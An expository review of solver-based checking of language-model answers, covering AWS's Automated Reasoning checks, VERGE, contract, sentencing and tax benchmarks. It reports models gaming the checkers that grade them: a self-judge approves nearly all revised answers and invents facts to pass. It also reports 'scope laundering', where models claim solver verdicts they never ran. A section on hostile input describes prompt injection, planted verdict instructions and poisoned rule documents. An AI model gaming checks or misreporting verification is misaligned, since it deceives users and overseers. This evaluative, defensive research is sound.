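Impossible verdicts also need care, because the rules may be wrong rather than the answer. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation* describes a sample program that responds to these verdicts by having the model rewrite the answer. In the case of the passenger whom Ryanair denied boarding, the fault was in the rules, so any rewrite that removed the contradiction would have misstated the events.

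AWS recommends checking the translation first to find out whether the rules are at fault. If the variables have the right values and the verdict is still wrong, the rules need correcting. If the translations disagree because two variables overlap, the variables' descriptions need rewriting. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced an automatic repair for each fault. The repair for descriptions needs neither a source document nor tests, so the person who approves it has to compare the new wording with the policy.

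### Rewriting an answer from the solver's feedback

In a rewriting loop, the application sends the rejected answer back to a language model with the translated claims and the rules or cases that the solver returned. The model writes a new answer, which goes through the checker again. AWS recommends limiting the loop, typically to two to five rounds. In the AWS diagram, an application that reaches the limit returns the best attempt with a warning, but in the AWS table, it blocks an answer that is still Invalid. Blocking is safer, since the solver has found a conflict with the rules.

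The feedback is most useful for Satisfiable answers, because the solver's cases show which condition is missing, such as buying credits in the park example.

Bayless and colleagues tested such a loop on questions about customer policies from six businesses. The checker approved 10.8% of the answers at first and 43.9% after three rounds. Most of the increase came from Satisfiable answers that gained a missing condition. Revision did much less for ambiguous and untranslatable answers. The researchers concluded that in those cases the policy model should be corrected instead, for example by adding a variable.

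The checker itself produced both percentages, and the paper doesn't report whether people found the revised answers correct or useful. A model can pass the check without improving its answer. If the feedback shows that parental leave requires more than 12 months of service, the model can add that condition, or it can invent a length of service for the employee. Both versions would be Valid because the solver treats every premise as true. The application should compare the premises of each revised answer with what the user wrote or with the company's records.

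### Optimizing against the checker

The same researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.7 revise answers on ConditionalQA-logic for up to ten rounds, with a different checker supplying the feedback each time. Other checkers then rated the final answers. The fourth and fifth columns are calculated from the paper's soundness scores.

| Checker giving feedback | Approved at first | Approved at the end | Of these, approved by the panel | Of these, approved by the solver-based checker | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer |
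|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver-based checker | 10.5% | 23.6% | 57% | same checker | 1 of 14 |
| Panel of three model judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | same checker | 13% | 9 of 14 |
| Single judge (Sonnet 3.7) | 42.0% | 99.8% | 56% | 10% | 14 of 14 |

The single judge, which was the same model that had rewritten the answers, approved 95% of them after one round and nearly all after ten. A judge with a prompt from the FACTS Grounding benchmark approved 81% of these final answers, the panel approved 56% and the solver-based checker approved 10%.

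These other judges are models too, and even the solver-based checker relies on models for its translations. The checker also rejects most correct answers, so its 10% approval rate doesn't mean that the other 90% were wrong. Comparing the revised answers with the originals is more informative. The panel had approved only 24% of the originals, so revising for the single judge made the answers more acceptable to other model judges, though much less than the single judge's own score suggests. The checker's approval rate hardly changed.

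The last column is the only one based on human labels. People had marked 14 questions as unanswerable from the source page, and the single judge ended up approving an answer to every one. (An answer that admitted this would count as an error too, so the measure may be harsh.)

Repeated attempts give wrong answers more chances to be approved. At its strict setting, the solver-based checker approved 2.5% of the wrong answers in the earlier test. If a model submitted ten wrong answers to the same question and each independently had a 2.5% chance of approval, at least one would pass 22% of the time. At the single judge's rate of 15.6%, the figure would be 82%. Real attempts resemble each other, which lowers the risk, but the feedback steers the model towards whatever the checker accepts.

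Feng and colleagues found that revision in VeriCoT, the system that checks reasoning step by step, raised the pass rate for chains of thought by an average of 12.3 percentage points. The share that both passed and matched the answer key rose by 9.5 points. Roughly three quarters of the additional passes were therefore right, compared with 84% to 94% of the chains that had passed without revision, so a pass seems to have become weaker evidence of a right answer.

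A company should therefore measure its error rates after revision, using human labels. It can also keep a second checker in reserve and never send that checker's feedback to the rewriting model.

### VERGE: naming the claims to change

Singh and colleagues designed VERGE to give the rewriting model more precise feedback. It splits an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. A language model then sorts the claims by type. Claims about logic, numbers and time go to Z3 once two of three candidate formulas prove logically equivalent. The rest, such as vague claims, go to five model judges.

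The researchers tested the sorting on 54 claims, some deliberately misleading. For example, "The score was 110 points" should go to the solver, but "The team gave 110% effort" should not. The model sorted 94% of the claims correctly and sent only one of the 32 unsuitable claims to the solver.

#### Minimal correction subsets

Suppose an answer about the sales contract makes three claims:

1. The buyer returned the toaster after 10 days.
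2. The buyer had broken the seal.
3. A refund is due.

Each claim is compatible with the contract on its own, but claims 2 and 3 can't both be true. A minimal correction subset is a set of claims whose removal makes the rest consistent with the rules, when removing only part of the set would not. Here, claim 2 alone is one such subset and claim 3 alone is the other. Removing claim 1 would not help, so the model can leave it unchanged.

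Logic can't determine which of the two subsets to choose. VERGE sorts the claims by confidence and goes through them in order, keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. If the claim about the broken seal comes before the one about the refund, VERGE keeps the seal claim and marks the refund claim for revision. In the opposite order, it would mark the seal claim, and the revised answer might promise a refund for an unopened toaster. Facts from the user or a record should therefore go in the fixed context, where they aren't open to revision.

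This method needs one solver call per claim, so 20 claims take 20 calls, whereas trying every combination would take more than a million. It doesn't always find the smallest subset of claims to change. If VERGE keeps a claim that conflicts with two later ones, the model has to change both later claims, even though changing only the earlier one would have been enough.

#### Results and the rule for accepting an answer

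The researchers compared versions of VERGE on six sets of problems, mostly logic puzzles and hard general questions, using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The averages below are calculated from their figures.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 74% |
| Solver for every type of claim | 68% |
| Feedback names the conflict but not what to change | 67% |
| Feedback reports only that there is a contradiction | 63% |
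| Model judges for every claim, no solver | 61% |

These scores come from answer keys, so they are better evidence of improvement than a checker's own approvals. Over ten rounds, accuracy rose on all six sets. When the model criticized its own answers without a solver, accuracy fell in 85% of trials.

The gain over ordinary prompting is less clear. The abstract reports an average gain of 18.7%, a later passage gives 9.3 points, and the main results imply about 23 points over step-by-step reasoning in prose. That baseline looks suspiciously weak. On FOLIO, GPT-OSS-120B scored only 32% when reasoning in prose, although the much older GPT-4 had reached 71% in the Logic-LM study.

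VERGE's rule for accepting answers can also let through unproved or contradicted claims. A proved claim scores 1, a claim supported by the model judges 0.9, a claim that the context allows but does not prove 0.7, and a contradicted claim 0. The system averages the scores, lowers the result if they vary, and accepts the answer if the result is at least 0.75 and the claims are consistent with each other. An answer supported only by model judges can therefore pass with a score of 0.9 and no proof. By the published formula, an answer with 24 proved claims and one contradicted claim would score 0.77. It could also pass, because the final consistency test leaves out claims that VERGE has already found contradictory. The contradicted claim could be an important one, such as the amount of a refund, so a company should block any answer containing a refuted claim.

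### Delays, charges and skipped checks

Each check in Bayless and colleagues' system takes 5 to 15 seconds. Three rounds of revision require four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds in total, plus the time for rewriting. VERGE takes 15 to 30 seconds per round for answers with more than 20 claims. The Z3 solver accounts for little of this, averaging less than a fifth of a second per verification. Most of the delay comes from the language models, so a faster solver would hardly help.

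AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The product checks only complete answers, so a chatbot can't display text as the model writes it without showing unchecked claims. It supports only American English, and source documents can have at most 50,000 characters. Checks take longer when the policy has more variables. AWS charges for each request whatever the verdict, so checking an answer and three revisions quadruples the charge. AWS suggests reusing verdicts for identical questions, but the application has to discard them when the policy changes.

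According to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningPolicy*, one configuration can include at most two policies. A company that splits its handbook into more than two policies needs several configurations and a way to send each question to the right one.

A check can also fail to run without anyone noticing. If a developer sends plain text through one of Amazon's interfaces without marking what to check, the request still succeeds. The only sign that the check didn't run is a count of zero "policy units" for automated reasoning in the response. An application should treat zero as "unchecked" and withhold the answer, because a program that looks only for bad verdicts would release it.

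### Hostile input

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions when it should only be processing the text. AWS says that its checker offers no protection against this and that the checks "validate exactly what you send them". It recommends running a separate content filter as well.

The simplest attack is for a customer to lie about a fact, which needs no injection. The solver will then reason correctly from a false premise. Checking important premises against a booking or staff record prevents this.

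An attacker could also try to mislead the models that write the formulas, for example into leaving out a condition. The solver would then give a correct verdict on the wrong formulas. Comparing three translations will not expose the attack if the attacker's text misleads all three models in the same way.

A corrupted rule document is more dangerous because it affects every later answer. If someone adds a false refund rule to the source, the policy model will contain it and the solver will cite it as proof. The fidelity report won't expose the change, since it compares the rules with the same corrupted document. Errors can also enter the document without an attacker. AWS suggests having a language model rewrite long documents as if-then rules before import, but warns that the model can invent rules or drop exceptions. In both cases, somebody has to compare the imported text with an approved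 original and control who can change it.

There seems to be no published test of such attacks on Amazon's checker. Bayless and colleagues measured ordinary errors, not deliberate deception. Singh and colleagues ran a small test of VERGE in which they altered the rules of a problem, for instance by changing "banned" to "permitted". VERGE followed the altered rules in all four kinds of case. That is right when the rules are genuine, but VERGE would probably also follow a rule planted by an attacker.

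### Verdicts that look like proofs

Singh and colleagues warn of "verified hallucinations", false statements that pass because a solver has proved a mistranslated version of them. They expect some users to trust a "verified" label without knowing whether a solver or a panel of models approved the claim. This concern is reasonable, but they did not test it on users, and there seems to be no study of how people respond to the verdicts of solver-based checkers. The expert who used HAIMEDA spent twice as long on his final review, so he evidently kept checking, but he is only one user and has to sign his reports.

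AWS recommends logging every check and describes the findings as mathematically verifiable proof for auditors. The log can prove that a claim's formula follows from particular rules, but an auditor also needs to know whether the formulas match the texts they were translated from. AWS's list of what to record includes the question, the answer, the translation, the rules, the policy version and every rewrite. A company should also record any text that was left untranslated, which the sample log entry omits.

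Customers won't read a log, so the answer itself has to include the assumptions behind the verdict. Unlike a green "verified" badge, the answer "You are eligible, based on 18 months of full-time service" gives an employee with only eight months of service a chance to notice the mistake.

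## Evidence from contracts and statutes

Lawyers routinely draw conclusions that a contract does not strictly entail, because they fill its gaps with unwritten assumptions. A solver can use such an assumption only if somebody adds it to the formulas. *Know Your Limits* measures how often conclusions about real contracts depend on these assumptions, and how language models and the solver Z3 deal with the gaps.

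### Relabelling confidentiality agreements

The researchers started with ContractNLI, a public dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage from an agreement with a statement and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The original labels reflect how a reader would normally understand the contract, but the researchers relabelled a sample using the solver's strict definition of entailment.

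| Change of label | Items |
|---|---|
| Entailment to neutral | 71 |
| Contradiction to neutral | 18 |
| Neutral to entailment | 14 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 4 |
| Between entailment and contradiction | 2 |

The paper's text gives a sample of 400 items, so 89 of 400, or 22%, would have lost a definite label. However, the new labels in the paper's table add up to 500, and the text gives a total of 610 after the researchers added modified items. The 500 looks more reliable because the added items were all meant to be entailed or contradicted, and 295 neutral items out of 610 is 48%, the share the paper gives for its largest class. With a sample of 500, 18% of the items lost a definite label, including about a third of those originally labelled as entailment.

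In one example, the duty of confidentiality covers all information disclosed, whatever the form of disclosure. Most lawyers would conclude that it can cover verbally conveyed information, but the new label is neutral because the passage never states that speech is a form of disclosure. When the researchers changed "verbally conveyed information" to "recorded information", the label became entailment, because the passage mentions recording.

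That assumption is harmless, but others could decide a lawsuit. Another agreement allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Inferring that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement assumes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. If the parties settled the purpose in a phone call instead, the inference fails. Both items are now labeled neutral, so the label does not distinguish an assumption about ordinary English from one about a fact that someone has to look up.

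Even people trained in formal reasoning found the strict definition hard to apply. Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the items, and their disagreements were mostly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral. A logician settled these cases. One of the paper's examples is debatable. In it, a recipient must return all tangible information on request and confirm the destruction of electronic copies, and the paper treats "the recipient may retain some information" as a contradiction. A solver would find a contradiction only if it were also given a rule that nobody may keep what they have to return and the premise that somebody had made the request. How strict the labels are therefore depends on which legal principles the annotators took for granted.

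### What the models and the solver got right

Five models classified the enlarged dataset using three methods. In the direct method, a model read the annotation guidelines and the text and chose a label. In the other two, it first translated the passage and the statement into formulas, along with any assumptions it treated as justified by the context. The model then reasoned about the formulas itself in one method, and Z3 tested them in the other.

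| Model | Direct | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 tests formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Formal structure clearly improved accuracy only for Claude, although the paper concludes that it improves accuracy in general. Qwen and Llama gained three or four points from reasoning over formulas, GPT-OSS stayed about the same and DeepSeek got worse. A structured prompt that did not ask for formulas lowered the accuracy of all five models. Z3 was less accurate than the model's own reasoning in every comparison. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%, more than Z3 scored with formulas from DeepSeek or Llama.

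Broken code explains part of Z3's low scores. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's items and 28.7% of Llama's still had no usable program, and the researchers counted these as errors. Excluding these items raises DeepSeek's solver score from 45.3% to 59%. A checker would not approve answers without a usable program, which would lower its recall but let none of the wrong ones through.

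For a checker, the direction of the errors matters more than overall accuracy, because calling a neutral statement entailed is a false approval, while calling an entailed statement neutral is only a false alarm. The next table gives each type of error as a share of all items.

| Model | Neutral called entailed: direct | Neutral called entailed: Z3 | Entailed called neutral: direct | Entailed called neutral: Z3 |
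|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% |

All five models show the same pattern. When they read the contract directly, they tend to add the missing assumption without mentioning it, so they find too many entailments. Z3 finds too few because it can't add assumptions, though it still accepts some unsupported entailments because the models wrote assumptions into the formulas.

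The paper's figures for Claude, the strongest model, are inconsistent. Z3's reported accuracy of 74.5% implies errors on 25.5% of the items, but the errors the paper lists add up to only 12%. Unusable programs can't explain the gap, because Claude produced none. If the list is right, Z3 was correct on 88% of the items and was more accurate than Claude's own reasoning. The paper also gives 25.5% as the rate of coding errors in Claude's programs, so it may have confused two measures. The most important comparison, between Z3 and Claude's own reasoning, is therefore uncertain for this model. Llama's figures don't add up either.

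#### Verdicts that the solver never gave

The prompt for the second method told the models to reach a verdict by running the solver, although they were only reasoning about the formulas. They often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" when an actual run of Z3 returned "neutral". The researchers call this scope laundering. Its frequency ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the unusable programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

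The models claimed a step they had not carried out partly because the prompt encouraged them to. Some of the reported verdicts probably matched the annotators' labels, but a user who reads "the solver confirms this" will believe that a proof exists. An application should therefore run the solver itself and take the verdict from the solver's output, never from the model's account of it.

The opposite failure was much rarer. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, Z3 correctly found an entailment or a contradiction that the model had missed even though the formulas contained the necessary constraint.

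### Sentencing in Chinese criminal cases

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4M, a system that uses the solver Z3 to help predict the outcomes of criminal cases in China. L4M stores articles of the criminal code as formulas that language models wrote in advance. Two language-model agents with separate instructions read the same case description. One argues for conviction and the other for acquittal, and each lists the relevant facts and articles. Another model turns both lists into formulas, and Z3 discards any article whose conditions the facts do not meet. If the formulas contradict each other, Z3 returns a small set of conflicting statements and the agents revise them, up to three times. A final model writes the judgment.

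In the researchers' example, a man with earlier drug convictions sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug for 1,000 yuan. The prosecuting agent emphasized that he had reoffended within five years. The defending agent pointed to the small quantity, his confession and a plea agreement. Z3 kept the articles on drug trafficking, repeat offenders and confession. It then tested the penalties for trafficking, starting with the most severe:

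| Condition | Penalty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Large quantity or severe circumstances | 15 years, life or death | No |
| 10 to 50 grams of methamphetamine | More than 7 years | No |
| Smaller quantity, serious circumstances | 3 to 7 years | No |
| Smaller quantity, no such circumstances | At most 3 years | Yes |

A language model then chose a sentence of two years and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The real court had imposed one year and two months and a fine of 11,000 yuan. The solver had correctly capped the sentence at three years, but the ten-month error arose in weighing a confession against a record of reoffending, for which the solver had no formula.

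#### How well L4M predicted the judgments

The researchers sampled from 11,200 real criminal cases and compared L4M's predictions with the courts' decisions. They scored its choice of articles by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision and recall measure predicted articles instead of approved answers.

| Measure | L4M | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for articles that define the offence | 0.75 | 0.70 (GPT-4o) |
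| F1 for general articles, such as the one on confession | 0.35 | 0.24 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Average sentencing error | 17.3 months | 16.0 months (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| The same, with the correct articles supplied | 12.1 months | 14.9 months (DeepSeek V3) |

The paper claims that L4M "dominates on both fronts", the accuracy and the legal validity of its sentences. But Claude predicted sentences more accurately unless the researchers supplied the correct articles, which nobody could do with certainty in a new case. Only 31% of the general articles that L4M selected applied. On the validity test, 94.1% of L4M's sentences passed, compared with 94.0% of GPT o4-mini's. The test checks only whether a sentence fits the articles that the system itself selected, so a sentence based on the wrong article can pass.

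It is also unclear how much the solver contributed. The researchers report that removing Z3 raised the average sentencing error to 25.3 months and lowered both F1 scores. All three figures are identical to those for a separate baseline, GPT-4o with a statute search tool. If the researchers reused that baseline, the comparison removed the two agents as well as the solver.

#### A stronger model and a modest gain

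*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents LexGuard, a successor to L4M that replaces the older models with GPT-5.2. On the articles that define the offence, GPT-5.2 without a solver had an F1 of 75.5%, about the same as the full L4M system, and LexGuard reached 79.0%. LexGuard also reduced the sentencing error, measured in a way that gives extra weight to large errors, from 14.5 to 12.7 months. On a second dataset, which includes cases with several defendants, its F1 was 78.1%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-5.2 alone.

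In a test of its components, LexGuard scored only 61% without Z3, while the plain model scored 70%. The solver is clearly necessary in this design, because the system did worse than the plain model when nothing filtered the agents' proposals. But comparing LexGuard with and without Z3 overstates the benefit to a user, which is the improvement over the plain model. That improvement ranged from about 2 to 9 points in these tests.

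LexGuard seems most useful for telling similar offences apart, such as theft and fraud. It selected exactly the right articles in 88.7% of such cases, compared with 58.6% for the plain model. But these percentages may not come from the same cases, because LexGuard's is consistent with a set of 62 cases and the plain model's with a set of 391.

The researchers also added misleading material that should not have affected the decision, such as invented legal authorities, irrelevant expert opinions and instructions to reach a particular verdict. These attacks succeeded 49.9% of the time against LexGuard and 56.3% against the plain model. Z3 offers little protection against them because language models still extract the facts and propose the articles.

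LexGuard used about ten model calls, 107 seconds and eight cents per case. It covers only statutes, and Chen and colleagues leave case law and deliberately vague rules to future work.

### How close these tests come to real disputes

Nobody seems to have published a test of such a system on a pending dispute. The Chinese experiments come closest because they used real cases, though courts had already decided them. Parties at trial often dispute what happened, but L4M's two agents take their facts from the same finished description. The agents can disagree about which facts matter but cannot introduce new evidence.

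*Know Your Limits* used authentic contracts, but its reference answers came from annotators, not from judges who had heard both parties. The round-trip experiments used real Texas statutes but tested only the translation of the rules. VeriCoT's tax questions came from a benchmark. Heydari and Leowald cite work on insurance contracts in which guided translation into logic produced better answers to coverage questions than ordinary prompting, while unguided translation often produced worse ones.

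These results are useful evidence about whether a system can apply a rule to agreed facts, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a lawyer disputed the facts or the interpretation of the rule.

### The objection that law is interpreted

Some legal scholars have a more basic objection, which more accurate translation would not resolve. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that turning a legal rule into code requires first removing its ambiguities, which is itself an act of interpretation. A programmer has to interpret the rule in advance, for cases that nobody has yet imagined, whereas a court does so after a dispute has arisen and the parties have argued about it.

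In this view, vague terms such as "reasonable" and "good faith" let a court adapt a rule to unexpected events and let the losing side argue for a different reading. Code could imitate this only with an ever-growing list of exceptions, which would still be incomplete. Hildebrandt therefore does not accept that precise code makes the law more certain. People can rely on the law partly because they can contest a reading of it before an independent court.

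Diver argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that a judge can present a decision as a deduction from a rule and some facts, but only after deciding what the rule means and how to classify the facts. A solver starts from the results of those decisions, so even code formally verified against a statute is one interpretation of the law, and a court may adopt another. Diver also worries that people who can't afford a lawyer may take a program's output as binding and never find out that they could have challenged it.

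Both scholars write mainly about programs that apply or enforce rules, such as self-executing contracts and automated decisions on welfare benefits. A program that only stops a chatbot from sending a doubtful answer has much less power, because the customer can still argue with the company or sue it. But if the company used the same policy model to refuse refunds automatically, their objection would fully apply.

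#### Leaving the decisive assumption to a lawyer

*Know Your Limits* proposes using a solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn a neutral verdict into an entailment or a contradiction. The paper acknowledges that a solver cannot settle what a contract means, so a lawyer would decide whether to accept those assumptions.

For the agreement that limits the use of information to the purpose of its disclosure, the candidate assumptions might be that the agreement states this purpose, that spoken information counts as disclosed, and that the recipient's subsidiaries are bound too. The solver can show that the first assumption is enough to prove the conclusion and that the other two are irrelevant. The lawyer then only has to check whether the agreement states the purpose, and can probably do so by reading the rest of it.

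This division of work is sensible, but the researchers have only proposed it and have not tried it with lawyers. It also depends on the list of candidates, which a language model or a person has to supply. The lawyer will not be asked about anything missing from that list, just as Monty's users are not asked about missing test cases.

Heydari and Leowald answer the objection by separating questions with a fixed answer from those that need judgement. Calculating a deadline under German law is an example of the first kind. If an event on 31 January starts a one-month period, the period ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day is a weekend or public holiday. A program can prove that the date it gives follows from the formalized rule.

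Their example of the second kind is whether the US Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce. Courts consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic. In the proposed system, a program would check that an argument addresses all five in the right order. A language model would assess each factor and give a reason, which a lawyer could dispute. The researchers say they have not yet tested this design against other legal AI systems.

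They also expect the second kind of question to become less common, since each precedent settles some cases that used to be open. One of their footnotes describes a case that shows the limits of this argument. An American appeals court held that a dredge was not a vessel, because an earlier decision had said the same of a similar construction platform. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the dredge was a vessel. A solver given the earlier decision as a rule would have proved the conclusion that the Supreme Court rejected. A lawyer reviewing such a proof therefore needs to know which precedents it relies on and whether a higher court might read them differently.

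## Evidence from tax and financial compliance

Most tax questions have one correct amount, and errors cost money, so tax is a convenient subject for measuring what a solver is worth. Jurayj and colleagues measured this on 100 tax calculations from SARA, a dataset on American federal income tax. SARA's creators lightly edited nine sections of the tax code to remove ambiguities, wrote cases for them, and translated both into Prolog by hand. The correct amounts are therefore certain, but the test leaves out disputes about interpretation.

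The researchers compared three methods:

- **Direct:** the model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax.
- **Prolog:** the model turns the statutes and the case into a program. If the program fails or runs for more than ten seconds, the system abstains.
- **Hand-coded statutes:** the model translates only the case. It receives five similar cases with their Prolog versions as examples, and the program uses SARA's own version of the statutes.

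These systems calculate an answer instead of checking one, but a checker could compare a chatbot's figure with theirs.

### What a wrong tax bill costs

An answer counts as right only if it matches the correct tax to the nearest dollar. The researchers also gave every outcome a cost:

| Outcome | Cost | Example with a correct tax of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | The full overpayment | $42,000 costs $2,000 |
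| Too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct tax | 20% of the underpayment | $30,000 costs $2,000 |
| Too low by a smaller amount | Nothing | $36,000 costs nothing |
| Abstention | $270 | $270 |

The 20% figure is the US penalty for a substantial underpayment, and $270 is what the average American spends on filing taxes, according to the IRS. The average cost per case is the lowest price a company could charge for the service if it paid for its own mistakes. It leaves out the cost of running the models, which was less than $1 per question.

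| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case | Part due to abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 | $0 |
| o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 | $27.00 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 | $0 |
| GPT-5, Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 | $91.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304.29 | $0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Prolog | 38 | 10 | 52 | $249.64 | $140.40 |
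| DeepSeek-R1, two agreeing direct answers | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94.20 | $59.40 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 | $270.00 |

With o3, using Prolog produced more right answers and cut the average cost of a wrong answer from about $14,600 to $136. The ten abstentions account for more than half of the remaining cost of $47.43.

GPT-5 got fewer answers right with Prolog than with the direct method, and the cost fell only because the system abstained in a third of the cases. Even this saving is uncertain, because the direct method's cost of $299.11 has a 90% margin of error of about $288.

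A solver is not always the better safeguard. With DeepSeek-R1, asking twice for a direct answer and abstaining when the two answers differed cost much less than using Prolog. The same method worked badly for o3, which gave matching wrong answers in 17 cases, at a cost of $3,472.29 per case.

A few very large mistakes dominate these costs. A program that always answered $0 would cost $16,227 per case, which implies that the correct taxes average at least $81,000. Few Americans owe that much, so comparing these costs with the $270 an average filer spends is misleading. Because the sums are so large, GPT-5's direct answers also cost more than never answering, even though three quarters of them were right.

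A program that runs can also give a far worse answer than the model would give directly. Llama 3.3, a smaller model, produced one right and 43 wrong answers through Prolog, at an average cost of $252,027.73.

### Hand-coded statutes and solved cases

Supplying the statutes in Prolog raised the number of right answers for most models:

| Model, with hand-coded statutes | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case |
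|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, two agreeing runs | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, two agreeing runs | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, agreeing with its own direct answer | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |
| o3 | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 18 | 4 | $468.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 16 | 44 | $378.73 |

The lowest cost, $15.78, belongs to a single GPT-5 run. The paper's text attributes this figure to two agreeing runs, but its table lists $29.28 for those. Requiring a second run to agree replaced three wrong answers and two right ones with abstentions, and the cost rose by $13.50, exactly the charge for five abstentions. The three wrong answers had therefore added nothing to the cost, presumably because they were small underpayments. A taxpayer might still count them as a cost, since the unpaid tax would be due with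 interest.

Jurayj and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse at this task than ordinary chat models. GPT-4.1 beat o3, and DeepSeek-V3 got almost twice as many cases right as DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may be trained to work through the steps that Prolog would carry out itself, when the task is only to put facts into the right form.

The safest combination required GPT-4.1's program to agree with its direct answer. It made no mistakes in 47 answers, though with so few, the true error rate could be about 6%. The two methods can go wrong in different ways, so their agreement is better evidence of a correct answer than agreement between two runs of the same method.

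These results depend on a lot of manual work to translate the statutes and a set of solved cases into formal logic. The solved cases also came from the same dataset as the test cases, so they probably resemble the test cases more than they would a real taxpayer's situation.

### Newer models on altered tax rules

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the SARA test with some newer models. They also used the hand-coded statutes, and counted only exact amounts as correct.

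| Model | Direct | Prolog with hand-coded statutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 83% |

Prolog still helped with calculations, but the advantage had shrunk to about one case for GPT-5.1. On SARA's other questions, which test whether a claim follows from the law, all 12 models did better without Prolog.

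Some of the direct scores may reflect memory, because SARA has been public since 2020. The researchers tested whether models could pick out its original wording from close paraphrases. Corrected for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro's recognition score was at least 90%, while GPT-4o's was between 25% and 29%. The researchers then changed the numbers in the statutes and the cases. Averaged over the 12 models, accuracy on the calculations fell from 58% to 50% for direct answers, but only from 83% to 80% with Prolog. Some drops were much larger, including o4-mini's fall from 85% to 70% with Prolog, so translation into logic does not fully protect against unfamiliar figures.

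Accuracy also depends heavily on the hand-coded statutes. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), models had to write the statutes' rules themselves for SARA's 35 hardest calculations. The best score was 44.4%, for o3 with Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 41.2% without Prolog, but there were too few cases for the difference to be meaningful. Dou and colleagues also examined the cases that three strong models failed every time. When the models had no examples to follow, 52% of these errors came from wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status, 35% came from the wrong rule, and only 13% were numerical. Most failures were programs that ran but returned a wrong amount, so automatic abstention would not have caught them.

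### When the taxpayer's facts conflict

A real client may give two incompatible answers on the same form, but SARA's cases are consistent. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) created 108 variants of SARA cases, each containing a contradiction. In one, Alice and Bob file both separately and jointly in 2017. The models could return "null" if the facts did not settle the tax.

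Four of the six models calculated the tax to within 10% in about nine out of ten of the original cases. When the facts contained a contradiction, these four gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time, without any warning. But when asked only to check the facts, they flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Using this check to block answers lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

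Asking for the tax three times and comparing the answers was a poor substitute, because the answers disagreed in only 11% to 35% of the cases with contradictions. The models seem to pick one of the two conflicting facts and use it in every calculation.

Prolog doesn't automatically detect contradictory facts, because it looks for a proof of an answer and does not test whether the facts are compatible. An SMT solver would find the conflict if the translation kept both statements and the rules barred a couple from filing both ways. The models flagged at least 95% of the contradictions about filing status but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants, partly because a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependant, which makes those conflicts less clear-cut.

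### Real tax returns

The strongest evidence on recent models comes from American tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn the forms and their official instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines, with one function for each calculated cell. They ran the program on example returns and had the model rewrite the function for each cell with a wrong value. They then tested the program on separate returns that accountants had written. The table shows the share of returns for 2025 in which every checked value was correct.

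| Model | No program, with web search | Program without repair | Program with ordinary debugging | Program with cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
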